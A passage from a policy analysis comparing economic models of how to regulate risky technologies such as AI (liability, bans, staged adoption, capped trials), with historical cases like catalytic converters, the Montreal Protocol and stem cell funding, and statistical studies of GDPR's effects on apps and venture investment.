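B should still get some scientists, since an advance on both paths is worth about 0.34, more than either alone. If a path's chance of advancing is the square root of its share of scientists, the best plan puts about 80% of them on A. An even split does only about 2% worse, while moving everyone to B does about a quarter worse. With these numbers, the exact split matters much less than having scientists on both paths.

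### Why liability can beat a ban

Gans compares four rules that a regulator could impose once A has proved harmful: a ban on research into A, a ban on using A, a tax on its use equal to the harm, and liability. A research ban does worst because firms can keep using the one-step version of A, at a net cost to society, but cannot improve it. A ban on use stops the harm. The tax does at least as well as the ban on use, and liability does at least as well as the tax.

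The reason is clearest when both paths advance in the second round, so that A has taken two steps and B one. The table shows each technology's value to an industry it suits perfectly, minus what the firm expects to pay.

| Rule | A is worth | B is worth | Share of industries using A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on using A | nothing | 1 | 0% |
| Tax on A equal to its harm | 0.5 | 1 | 33% |
| Liability for either technology | 0.5 | 0.6 | 45% |
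| Best for society | 0.5 | 0.4 | 56% |

A regulator can tax only demonstrated harm, so technology B escapes the tax although it may also be harmful. Firms then use too much of B, and scientists see too little reward in improving A. Liability covers both technologies, because a firm that adopts B knows it may have to pay later. It still falls short of the ideal because nobody can pay more than the technology earns. B earns 1 and has a 0.4 probability of causing harm of 1.5, so its users expect to pay 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, which is less than the expected harm of 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6.

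A regulator who could tax expected harm on both paths would get the best result, at least for some relationships between effort and success. If the regulator can tax only A, the right rate here is 0.75, half the actual harm, because that restores the balance between A and untaxed B. A tax equal to the harm is the textbook remedy for an externality, but it works as intended only when the alternatives are also taxed for their harm.

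Bans also have a credibility problem. If researchers kept working on A despite a ban on its use, and took it to a second step, a regulator would want to lift the ban. Researchers who expected this would keep working. Gans sets the problem aside by assuming that regulators keep their word.

These results hold when the harm is moderate. If δ were 2.5, A would be worth −0.5 even after two steps, and a ban would make much more sense. Gans concedes that even assuming a working liability system is optimistic, which is one reason governments use bans.

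### Waiting for news

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, start from different assumptions and recommend much more caution. In their model, every industry begins with an old technology and may switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, causing harm in proportion to its quality. If it does, some industries that have already adopted it can't go back. Their example is language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even if they prove to harm learning.

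People in this model learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. The updating formula is the one above with e^(−λt) in place of (1 − I), where t is the number of years without a disaster and λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if one is coming. Because people learn by waiting, the best policy is to let industries adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do least harm.

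An earlier version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), attaches numbers to this:

- The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, and society discounts the future at 4%.
- There is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, on average after 20 years.
- Half of the industries that adopt the technology can't switch back.
- The harm is between one and five times what an industry produces.

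On these figures, full adoption takes about 40 years. The formula puts the first adoption around year 18, when the probability of disaster has fallen to about 9%. By year 25 about a seventh of industries should be using the new technology, and by year 40 more than three quarters.

If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes longer, almost 60 years. The dangers of a faster-growing technology also grow faster. When growth is close to the discount rate, the distant future counts for nearly as much as the present, so a delay of some years matters little. Faster growth brings the first adoption forward, to about year 9, but slows the spread after that.

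Firms adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the harm, and they may adopt it in the wrong order. For example, disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so the platform might be among the first to adopt when it ought to be among the last. A uniform tax can't correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax for each industry could, but setting those taxes requires very detailed information. They also show that keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until a set date, while leaving the others free to adopt it, is simpler and improves on no regulation.

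Acemoglu and Lensman's model covers how fast people adopt a technology but leaves out what scientists choose to work on. In it, the new technology improves at the same rate whatever the government does. The forty-year figure depends on guesses about the chance of disaster and the number of industries that couldn't switch back to the old technology. Acemoglu and Lensman say nobody knows the parameters well, and faster adoption could be best if regulation or something else prevented misuse.

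### Testing, then permission

Neither of these models includes a developer who underestimates the danger. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a developer who can release a product to everyone at once or first to a limited group. The developer is sincerely more optimistic than the regulator, who can't observe how optimistic the developer is.

A hypothetical product is worth €100 million a year to its users. The regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that it does €2 billion of harm a year, an expected €200 million, while the developer puts the chance at 2%, an expected €40 million. Under full liability, the developer expects a gain of €60 million and releases to everyone, although the regulator expects a €100 million loss to society. Liability would align their decisions if they agreed on the probability of harm.

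It would also fail if they agreed but the developer couldn't pay. If a court could recover at most the year's €100 million of revenue, a developer who put the risk at 10% would expect to pay only €10 million and would therefore release. Guerreiro and colleagues mention that large insurers have been trying to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies.

The regulator could instead charge the expected €200 million in advance. This would stop an immediate release to everyone, but it wouldn't produce the right amount of testing. An optimistic developer expects the trial to clear the product, so it overvalues the trial and enrols too many people. To correct this, the regulator would need to vary the tax with each developer's beliefs, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

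In Guerreiro and colleagues' solution, the regulator caps the size of the trial, then uses the result to decide whether to allow a full release or order a withdrawal. The cap balances what the trial can reveal against the harm it may do. A trial of m people has a (m/κ)^α chance of revealing anything, where κ is the number needed to be certain and α (a different quantity from the one in the climate model) is less than 1. If κ is a million and α is a half, 10,000 testers give a 10% chance, and it takes 250,000 to reach 50%. The first testers add the most to this chance, so some testing is always worthwhile, at least when running a trial has no fixed cost. This rule lets the regulator reach the best outcome without knowing what the developer believes, even if the developer couldn't pay for a disaster.

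Guerreiro and colleagues point out that Anthropic has since done something similar voluntarily. In April 2026, it gave a limited group access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before a wider release.

The model defines the best outcome by the regulator's beliefs, and the developer is never more pessimistic than the regulator. If the regulator instead overestimated the danger, the same rule would block good products. The model also leaves out lobbying and the cost of compliance, though Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge both.

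Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro have changed their conclusions between versions. Their 2023 abstract found that regulatory approval alone was not enough, and recommended mandatory testing together with liability (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro 2023). A version revised in September 2024 lets the developer choose how novel the product is, and more novelty means more uncertainty about harm (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles 2023). Testing and approval then don't quite work. Under fairly mild conditions, developers choose more novelty than is good for society because they ignore most of the harm to others. The regulator could threaten to reject anything too novel, but once a useful product exists, it would rather approve it. The main model of 2026 leaves out the choice of novelty, so the claim that regulation reaches the best outcome applies to release but not to research.

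The 2024 version also shows that testing can justify bolder research. In one numerical example, the unregulated developer picks a novelty level of 0.6, on an arbitrary scale, and releases to everyone. A planner who had to release immediately would pick 0.16, but one who could test first would pick 10.7, because a bad result would only lead to withdrawal. A rule requiring tests before release could therefore encourage ambitious projects rather than hold them back.

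### Which assumptions cause the disagreements

The three AI models differ as follows:

| | Gans | Acemoglu and Lensman | Guerreiro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people learn of harm | Wide use | The passing of time | A limited trial |
| Whether users can go back | Yes | Often not | Yes, in the main case |
| Whether harm grows with quality | No, in the main case | Yes | Quality is fixed |
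| Who could pay for the harm | Users and developers, up to what the technology earns | Not the issue: only rules set in advance | Often nobody, and the developer underestimates the bill |
| Best policy | Liability, sometimes with more research on the harmful path | Slow adoption, riskiest uses last | A capped trial, then approval or withdrawal |

The models differ on how people learn whether a technology is harmful. In Gans's example, the chance of harm is 40%. If only use reveals harm, that chance is still 40% after 20 years without use. If time reveals it, at Acemoglu and Lensman's rate of 5% a year, the chance falls to about 20% over the same period, even without use. A trial covering a tenth of the economy lowers the chance only to 37.5% in Gans's model, but it might settle the question in Guerreiro and colleagues' model. Each model could be right about a different harm. A few hundred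 testers can find out whether a chatbot helps people make a weapon, but not how it affects elections.

**Reversal.** In Gans's example, a year of use brings an expected net gain of 0.4, and if the technology proves harmful, everyone stops. If half the users instead couldn't stop for ten years and lost 0.5 in each, the expected loss from being stuck would be 1.0 (a 0.4 probability of harm × 0.5 of users × 0.5 a year × 10 years). It is then better to wait if the harm would come to light within a year even without use. If only use would reveal it, waiting just postpones the same gamble, and a small trial is the natural compromise. Where release can't be undone at all, as is nearly the case with published model weights, Guerreiro and colleagues find no role for a trial, and the regulator allows whatever it expects to do more good than harm.

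**Whether harm grows with ability.** The argument for more research on the harmful path depends on harm staying at 1.5 while the benefit rises from 1 to 2. If harm grew in proportion to the benefit, it would reach 3 after the second step, and the net loss would double from 0.5 to 1. Gans discusses this case and agrees that it removes the more complicated trade-offs. Which assumption fits probably varies across uses of AI. A medical assistant can improve without leaking more patient data, but a model that writes better software can usually write better cyberattacks too.

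Liability works well for harm that a court can trace and a company can afford to pay for. If an AI tool gives faulty tax advice, customers can sue and the company can pay. The developer of a model that helped to start an epidemic could pay for only a small fraction of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to be careful. The two sides agree more than their main conclusions suggest. Gans favours prohibition when harm is very large, and Guerreiro and colleagues favour liability when the harm is traceable, the developer can pay and there is little disagreement about the risk.

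### What the models imply for EU-style duties

Guerreiro and colleagues see the EU's bans and regulatory sandboxes as close to the best policy in their model, and US reliance on lawsuits as suitable if developers understand the risks best. None of these papers analyses the duties on providers of general-purpose models, which apply before any harm appears, so applying the papers' economic models to those duties is an inference.

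The climate model suggests that the duties are an incomplete way to steer innovation. Like a tax, they make risky designs more expensive, but they don't fund work on safer ones, so they would have to be heavier to move as many researchers as a policy that did both. Public grants for safety research, such as Britain's, are closer to the missing subsidy. The training-compute threshold is also only a rough substitute for the model's tax on dirty technology, since compute is an imperfect measure of risk.

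In Gans's model, a duty that applies before anyone knows which path is harmful is hard to justify unless it produces information or reduces the harm. The EU's duties are meant to do both. Reporting serious incidents helps people learn from use, which is how they learn in his model. The duty to reduce risks adds an option he doesn't include, in which scientists make A less harmful instead of more productive. If a safeguard cut the harm from 1.5 to 0.9, A would be worth keeping after a single step. The Commission's power to take a model off the market resembles his ban on use, which he ranks below taxes and liability when harms are moderate.

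Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports placing strict limits on the most dangerous uses first. The AI Act's sorting of uses by risk is consistent with this approach, but the 2026 amendment delays the duties for high-risk uses, which works against it, at least for uses that are hard to reverse. Duties on the AI model itself can't correct this, because they are the same however the customer uses it.

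Guerreiro and colleagues recommend testing AI models and having a regulator decide whether to approve their release. The EU requires the testing but leaves the decision to the provider, which applies limits that it set itself. An optimistic provider will tend to set generous limits, a problem that a regulator's approval avoids. The Commission can step in after release, but the cap on its fines doesn't depend on how much harm the model did.

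The models are least informative about how much regulation slows progress. The climate model and Gans's model fix the number of scientists, and Acemoglu and Lensman's fixes the rate of improvement. Rules in these models can move research from one path to another or delay its use, but they can't make a company hire fewer researchers or leave Europe. Only the 2024 version of Guerreiro and colleagues' model lets regulation change how ambitious a developer is. Its results depend on how much uncertainty novelty adds, and nobody has estimated that for AI.

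## Cases in which governments redirected research

Legislators postpone deadlines and scientists find other funders, but economic models usually assume that regulators keep their commitments and researchers stay where they are. The five cases below are American or began with American pressure. They cover a product standard, a phase-out by treaty, a condition on grants, a large military purchase and an attempt to discourage publication.

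### The catalytic converter

The 1970 amendments to the US Clean Air Act are the best-known technology-forcing rule, which Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, define as a standard that existing technology cannot meet. New cars had to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel (hydrocarbons) than 1970 models by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxide than in 1971 by 1976. The law set limits in grams per mile and left the method to the carmakers. The head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the standards for a year if the companies couldn't meet them, a provision that Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, calls a safety valve.

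Carmakers first tried to adjust their engines. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, argue that the strictness of the emission limits, especially those on nitrogen oxides, eventually pushed them to adopt the catalytic converter, an exhaust device that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. The converters on 1975 models burned off carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, but breaking down nitrogen oxides takes the opposite reaction, which removes oxygen. The "three-way" converter that followed around 1981 does both, but only within a narrow range of air-fuel mixtures, so carmakers added electronic engine controls. The law did not require a particular device, so companies could try different approaches. Honda and Chrysler developed new kinds of engine, while Ford and General Motors built converters of different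 designs.

Lee and colleagues counted 2,098 successful US patent applications on car emission control between 1970 and 1998. Patenting rose sharply in the early 1970s, fell from the middle of the decade, and stayed below fifty a year until the late 1980s. It rose again around the time Congress tightened the limits in 1990. They measured strictness by the estimated cost per car of the equipment the rules required. Higher costs were associated with more patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, among suppliers as well as carmakers, and the link was stronger in the earlier period. In 1978–81, after Congress had postponed the deadlines, the link was weakly negative. That fits the idea that delay weakens the incentive to invent, but Lee and colleagues suggest that the industry may also have already developed the main invention by then.

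The timing is persuasive, and the study controlled for car patents in general. But every company selling cars in the United States faced the same rule, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

The equipment needed for a 90% cut cost about $746 a car. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether companies had taken the engineers from other projects, so it is unknown how much other research was lost, if any. Converters also emitted a mist of sulphuric acid, which the EPA's head considered a potentially serious health hazard, according to a document in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. But they also needed unleaded petrol, and the EPA's rules requiring it in new cars with converters began the removal of lead from American petrol in 1974, according to *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*.

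The EPA and Congress repeatedly delayed the deadlines. When the EPA refused a one-year suspension, the big three carmakers and a truck maker challenged the refusal in the D.C. Circuit, in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The court sent the decision back, and in April 1973 the EPA set easier interim standards. Time reported that the consumer advocate Ralph Nader called them a capitulation, while the chairman of General Motors still thought they were too strict. In 1977 Congress postponed the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the other two to 1981. It also loosened the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile, which reduced the required cut from 90% to about 75%.

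The full cuts in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide therefore came five or six years late. Lee Iacocca and other car executives had warned that the 90% requirement "could prevent continued production of automobiles". Thirty years later, every new car had equipment that could remove more than 95% of all three pollutants. However, the converter did not reduce carbon dioxide emissions, and by making petrol engines cleaner it gave companies less reason to replace them.

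### Ozone-safe chemicals

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, high-income countries agreed to halve their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1998. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a complete phase-out and added more chemicals. The treaty restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that hadn't joined and threatened to ban trade in products made with the chemicals, so a company couldn't escape the rule simply by moving its factory.

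Some manufacturers looked for substitutes for CFCs in the late 1970s but stopped around 1981, because they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much and saw little sign of regulation. Chemists knew that the promising molecules were those structured like CFCs but with fewer chlorine atoms. But somebody still had to test whether these were toxic, learn to make them cheaply in bulk, and redesign refrigerators, air conditioners and cleaning equipment to use them.

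In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2023) measured how research on substitutes for CFCs changed after the 1987 Montreal Protocol. She searched American patents and a large collection of scientific journals for the names of 14 possible substitutes, and compared them with industrial air pollutants unrelated to ozone. Before 1987 the two groups followed parallel trends. From 1988 to 1992, the average substitute gained about 21 more patents a year relative to the comparison group, an increase of almost 400% over its pre-treaty average of 5.4 a year. Scientific articles rose by more than 500%.

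Many patents mention several substitutes, so this method counts those patents more than once. Dugoua therefore also used a method called synthetic control, which compared the 14 molecules as a single group with a weighted mix of the pollutants. This gave increases of about 135% for patents and 177% for articles. These figures are probably safer, and they are still large.

Other accounts give the treaty less credit. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) points out that the few firms that made the harmful chemicals also had the substitutes. According to Dialogue Earth, DuPont, which had a quarter of the CFC market, identified the leading alternative in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. Dugoua replies that if companies had been hiding finished inventions, they would have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty was signed. But patenting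 climbed gradually, and the rise became statistically clear only in 1989. The two accounts are compatible, because DuPont had a promising molecule in 1980 but little reason to turn it into a product until governments began to eliminate the market for CFCs.

Dugoua knows of no public programme that paid specifically for research on CFC substitutes, so companies and their customers probably bore most of the cost. Her figures don't show what other research the companies gave up. Three quarters of the organisations that patented substitutes held no patents on the comparison chemicals, so they can't have abandoned much work on those, but they may have dropped other research.

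Within a decade, production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80%. But some of the new chemicals turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to negotiate another amendment in 2016 to reduce them. The ban also needed enforcing, because factories and products released an unexpected 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes of one banned CFC between 2012 and 2019.

### Limits on stem cell funding

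In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Obtaining them destroys an embryo, and many Americans did not want their taxes to pay for that. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced a compromise under which federal grants could support research on existing cell lines (colonies of cells that keep renewing themselves), but not the creation of new lines or research on them. States, companies and charities could still fund work on new lines.

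*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the policy's effect through citations. It counted the later papers that cited 16 early papers in the field, separating American from foreign work. It did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, an equally new technique for switching genes off that the policy didn't affect. The comparison gave an estimate of how American stem cell research would have developed without the policy.

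Furman and colleagues estimated that American follow-up research was 51% lower in 2001, while scientists waited to learn what the new administration would do, 59% lower in 2002–03 and 29% lower in 2004–07. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The pattern was similar when they used ordinary papers from the same journals as the comparison. When they used research on adult and animal stem cells instead, only the 2002–03 decline remained. They trust that comparison least, because laboratories could move between the two fields, but it makes the size of the decline less certain than its timing.

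Scientists found two main ways around the limits. Rich universities raised private money. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million in donor support by 2006. Other scientists worked with colleagues abroad, and papers with both American and foreign authors fell only in 2001. State money came too late to start the recovery, since New Jersey awarded the first state grants in December 2005.

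The 2001 limits on federal funding for embryonic stem cell research mostly hurt scientists without rich donors. Output dropped by about a third at the top 25 American universities but then recovered almost completely. At other institutions it dropped by 46% and did not recover in the same way. A laboratory that took both federal and private money had to keep the two kinds of work physically separate, with duplicate staff and equipment. "I'm limiting my effort in this field," Fred Gage of the Salk Institute told The Scientist, in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*. Mouse cells had also contaminated most of the approved cell lines, which made them of little use for treating patients.

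The policy kept federal money away from new cell lines, as Bush intended. It delayed American research for a few years but didn't end it, and President Obama lifted the limits in 2009. The biggest change of direction came in 2006 and 2007, when Shinya Yamanaka's group in Japan reprogrammed ordinary adult cells to behave much like embryonic ones. Thomson's laboratory was close behind with human cells. The breakthrough suited opponents of embryo research, but because it came from Japan, it is difficult to credit American funding rules for it. Furman and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot capture entirely new approaches like this one.

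### Light-water reactors

After the Second World War, the US Navy wanted a reactor small enough for a submarine. Admiral Hyman Rickover's programme tried two designs, one cooled by ordinary ("light") water and one by liquid sodium. The light-water submarine *Nautilus* first sailed on nuclear power in 1955. The sodium reactor leaked, and the Navy replaced it. The Navy was not mainly concerned with whether either design would suit a power station on land.

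Rickover's team then adapted a light-water reactor planned for an aircraft carrier for use in the first full-scale American civilian nuclear plant, which began operating in 1957 at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Westinghouse, which had built the submarine's reactor, later sold reactors of this type to electricity companies. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that light water's head start locked civilian nuclear power into that design, at the expense of heavy-water reactors. Gans notes that Canada was the exception and stayed with heavy water.

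Nobody can observe what other reactor designs might have become with the investment that light water received. Canada's heavy-water reactors have run for decades, so an alternative worked, but heavy water is expensive to produce, so this doesn't prove that the alternative would have been better. France abandoned its own gas-cooled design for light water in 1969, either because light water was superior or because American companies had too long a lead by then. The evidence for lock-in is therefore stronger than the evidence that another design would have been better.

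The Navy chose a reactor design to power its submarines, and that choice also determined the design of civilian power plants. No government body had examined which design was best for civilian electricity with the same care. When the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 turned the American public against nuclear power, the industry had no well-developed alternative design to offer.

### Academic cryptography in the 1970s

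Until the mid-1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA) did almost all the cryptography research in the United States. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised a practical system. No law required academics to consult the NSA before publishing. But in July 1977 an NSA employee, apparently acting on his own, warned a professional association of engineers that presenting such work at international meetings might violate arms export rules. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, barring him from disclosing his invention.

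The researchers mostly carried on. At a conference in October 1977, Hellman followed the advice of Stanford's lawyers and presented his students' work himself, to spare the students legal risk. The MIT group delayed sending out copies of its paper but eventually sent them. After protests, the government withdrew the secrecy order against Davida within months.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. In 1981, a group convened by the American Council on Education, which represents universities, recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes but not insist on them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

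Voluntary review took some of researchers' time and made them somewhat more cautious, but it didn't stop the field from growing. A request not to publish worked only if everyone who had the paper complied. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented. Somebody gave the paper to John Gilmore, a computer activist, who posted it online. The government had more influence over products. Until about 2000, export rules led many American companies to sell weak encryption abroad, even though researchers everywhere could read about strong encryption.

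The 2026 request to AI labs is about the same subject, but it went to a few companies that keep their strongest models private and depend more on official goodwill than tenured professors do.

### What separated success from failure

The table sets out the main differences.

| Case | Target | Near substitute | Who had to change | Way round the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Grams per mile | Catalysts, unproven on cars | A few carmakers and their suppliers | None for cars sold in the US |
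| CFCs | Quantity produced and used | Related molecules, not ready for use | A few chemical companies | Narrow, because the treaty restricted trade |
| Stem cells | Age of the cell line | Approved lines, mostly poor | Many laboratories | Private money and foreign partners |
| Reactors | A working submarine | Several rival designs | A few contractors | Countries could develop their own |
| Cryptography | None that outsiders could check | None | Any mathematician | Publish anyway |

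The clear successes, the rules on cars and CFCs, regulated products. A Japanese carmaker had to meet the same limits as Ford to sell in America, so companies gained nothing by moving their research abroad. The stem cell and cryptography policies applied to researchers, who mostly disagreed with the officials and could go to another funder or country.

*Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) found that regulation did more than public research spending to induce invention in equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from power station smoke, and that even the expectation of regulation helped. Where neither rules nor customers create a market for a technology, government spending can be decisive, as it was for the Navy's reactor. Private money can also defeat a limit on public funding, as it did at Harvard.

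AI meets some of these conditions. Only a few companies train the most capable models, at least for now, and the EU's rules apply to any model on its market, wherever the developer trained it. For certain harms, regulators can also set a target that an inspector can check, and companies can offer a close substitute for the harmful product. For example, an image generator that refuses to undress people serves nearly all the same customers as one that doesn't. Rules on such harms resemble the car standards, and companies will probably find ways to meet them.

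These conditions are much weaker for the risks that worry supporters of a ban on superintelligence. Nobody can measure loss of control in anything like grams per mile, and training compute is only a rough proxy. A safer model may not be a close substitute if the customer wants the dangerous ability itself, such as finding flaws in software. Private investment is so large that conditions on government grants would barely affect the leading companies. Ideas and published model weights also cross borders more easily than cars or tonnes of chemicals. A national ban on a line of AI research would therefore look more like the stem cell policy, though it would be more likely to hold if the research needed huge data centres. The Montreal Protocol is the model for stopping an activity from moving abroad, but it started with a modest cut that industry thought it could achieve, and governments tightened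 it as substitutes improved.

Another difficulty is that regulation can take years to work. The car standards took about a decade to take full effect, and patents on CFC substitutes rose clearly only after two years. AI developers release new models every few months, so a rule that took as long to work could apply to a kind of system that is no longer sold.

### Why famous cases mislead

All five cases are well known because they had memorable results. Historians and economists rarely study rules that changed nothing, or projects that engineers dropped to do work a rule required. These cases therefore probably make steering look more powerful than it usually is, and may hide some of its drawbacks.

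In 1969 the US Department of Transportation began trying to make carmakers install passive restraints, such as airbags, which protect people without any action on their part. Gerard and Lave compare this less celebrated effort with the emissions standards of the same period, as do Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) in *Innovation and Technology Policy*. Officials delayed the requirement, withdrew it, and reinstated it after losing in the Supreme Court. Airbags became compulsory in all new cars only with the 1998 model year, almost three decades after the effort began.

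The airbag rule met most of the conditions in the table. Engineers could measure the forces on a crash-test dummy, the same few carmakers had to comply, and imported cars faced the same requirement. Gerard and Lave conclude that the way officials carry out a technology-forcing rule strongly affects whether the new technology develops and spreads. Congress postponed the emissions limits several times but never dropped them, so a carmaker that did nothing took a serious risk. By contrast, carmakers that waited on airbags were right for many years to expect that the government would not force them to install them.

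## Statistical studies of earlier rules and programmes

A researcher with records of every company in a country, or every app in a store, can count those that ignored a rule as well as those that responded. It is harder to estimate what they would have done without the rule. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period. Suppose European start-ups close 100 investment deals a month before a law and 90 afterwards, while American start-ups go from 200 to 220. If European deals would also have grown by 10% without the law, they would have reached 110, so the law reduced them by 20, or 18%.

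### The amount of innovation

When a French company reaches 50 employees, labour law requires it to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. Because these rules have nothing to do with technology, they are a useful test of whether administrative cost alone discourages invention. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, matched patents with the tax records of 182,347 French companies between 1994 and 2007, all of which had between 10 and 100 workers when they entered the data.

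The share of companies that have patented something rises almost in a straight line with size, drops just below 50 workers, and rises again more slowly beyond 50. Companies near the threshold might differ in other ways, so Aghion and colleagues also tested how some 20,600 exporting manufacturers reacted when foreign demand for their products grew. At most of them, a 10% rise in demand led to about 1.4% more patents. At companies with 45 to 49 workers, the same estimates imply about 3.7% fewer patents, which is consistent with managers preferring to stay small.

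They estimated the national total by fitting an economic model to these patterns. In the model, the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7%, which lowers yearly growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The estimated loss in innovation requires much stronger assumptions than the dip does, because most of it comes from companies that are already past the threshold and invent less than they otherwise would.

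The rules also unintentionally changed the direction of innovation. Companies cut back on minor improvements but not on radical inventions. Aghion and colleagues found this whether they identified radical inventions by later citations or by the novelty of a patent's wording. An improvement that takes a company from 49 workers to 52 may not be worth the extra duties, but one that takes it to 200 probably is. Patents also shifted towards labour-saving automation.

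The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, is a closer parallel to the AI Act. It covers any company that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based, and sets fines of up to €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is higher. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the second quarter of 2018. The number of new apps fell by 47.2% after the law took effect.

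The apps that left together held only about 3% of the market, so the apps that were never launched matter more. Developers can rarely tell in advance which app will succeed, so halving the number of attempts also removes about half of the eventual hits. Consistent with this, the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, and new apps' share of usage fell by 45%. Janßen and colleagues estimate that, in the long run, consumers would lose about a third of the value they get from apps.

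These effects are huge, and the one on exits is doubtful. The Oxford computer scientists Kollnig and Binns point out in a *Response* (2022) that Google announced a clean-up of outdated apps in December 2017, its first on that scale in ten years. Nearly 117,000 apps disappeared from its store on one day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the law took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store had no comparable drop.

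Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no unaffected comparison group. Within a year, 42.1% of apps by EU developers had left Google Play, as had between 37.7% and 50% of apps by developers in each of six other countries, including India and Japan. They take this as a sign that the GDPR had effects far outside Europe, but Google's clean-up would have produced the same pattern. Apps that asked for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave in the first quarter after the law. This seems to be an effect of the GDPR, but Google had also threatened to remove apps that collected such data without a privacy policy.

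Google's clean-up of its app store can't explain why the number of new apps also halved in Apple's. But the decline began in both stores before the law took effect, which could be because developers saw the law coming or because the market was running short of new ideas. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. That suggests the law had a real effect, but hardly one large enough to halve the number of new apps. However, the survey missed developers who had given up altogether.

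In return, the law brought a modest gain in privacy. The share of new apps that requested at least one sensitive permission fell from about 50% to 44%, and part of that fall continued an earlier trend.

Investors also seem to have reacted. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture deals in the EU with those in the United States and the rest of the world from January 2014 to April 2019. Monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS. The fall was about 31% for companies that depend heavily on data, and most of it came after the law took effect in 2018 rather than after the EU adopted it in 2016. Both findings suggest that the law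 caused the fall.

The comparison with the United States has a flaw, however, because the law may have affected American deals too. Suppose each side has 100 deals a month and investors respond to the law by moving 10 from Europe to America. Europe now has 90 and America 110, so difference-in-differences gives a loss of 18%, although Europe lost only 10% and the world lost none. The similar result for the rest of the world is somewhat reassuring, but the size of the effect remains uncertain. The data also end eleven months after the law took effect, and the fall was largest in the first six.

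Later work has narrowed the claim. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment*, found that EU deals led by American investors fell by about 21% relative to deals in the United States. Deals led by EU investors fell by about 13%, but this was not statistically significant. American investors also became more likely to join deals as junior partners to European investors.

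A revised version by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) also compares industries that depend heavily on data with those that don't. This removes the effect of anything that affected all European start-ups at once, such as a general slowdown. It finds a relative fall of 19.2% in financing rounds with American investors and no European ones. The best-supported effect of the GDPR on investment is therefore that American investors became less willing to back European data companies without European co-investors. The effect on total investment is less certain, and venture deals don't measure inventions.

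The GDPR's effect on AI is harder to detect. Desmet's master's thesis, *The effect of the GDPR on AI innovation* (2025), examined patents, publications and start-up investment from 2014 to 2020. Most of the estimated effects were negative, but not statistically distinguishable from zero. A moderate loss could easily go undetected in country-level data of this kind.

### The direction of innovation

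In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tested the theory of directed technical change with several decades of car industry patents from 80 countries. They counted patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those on internal combustion engines as dirty.

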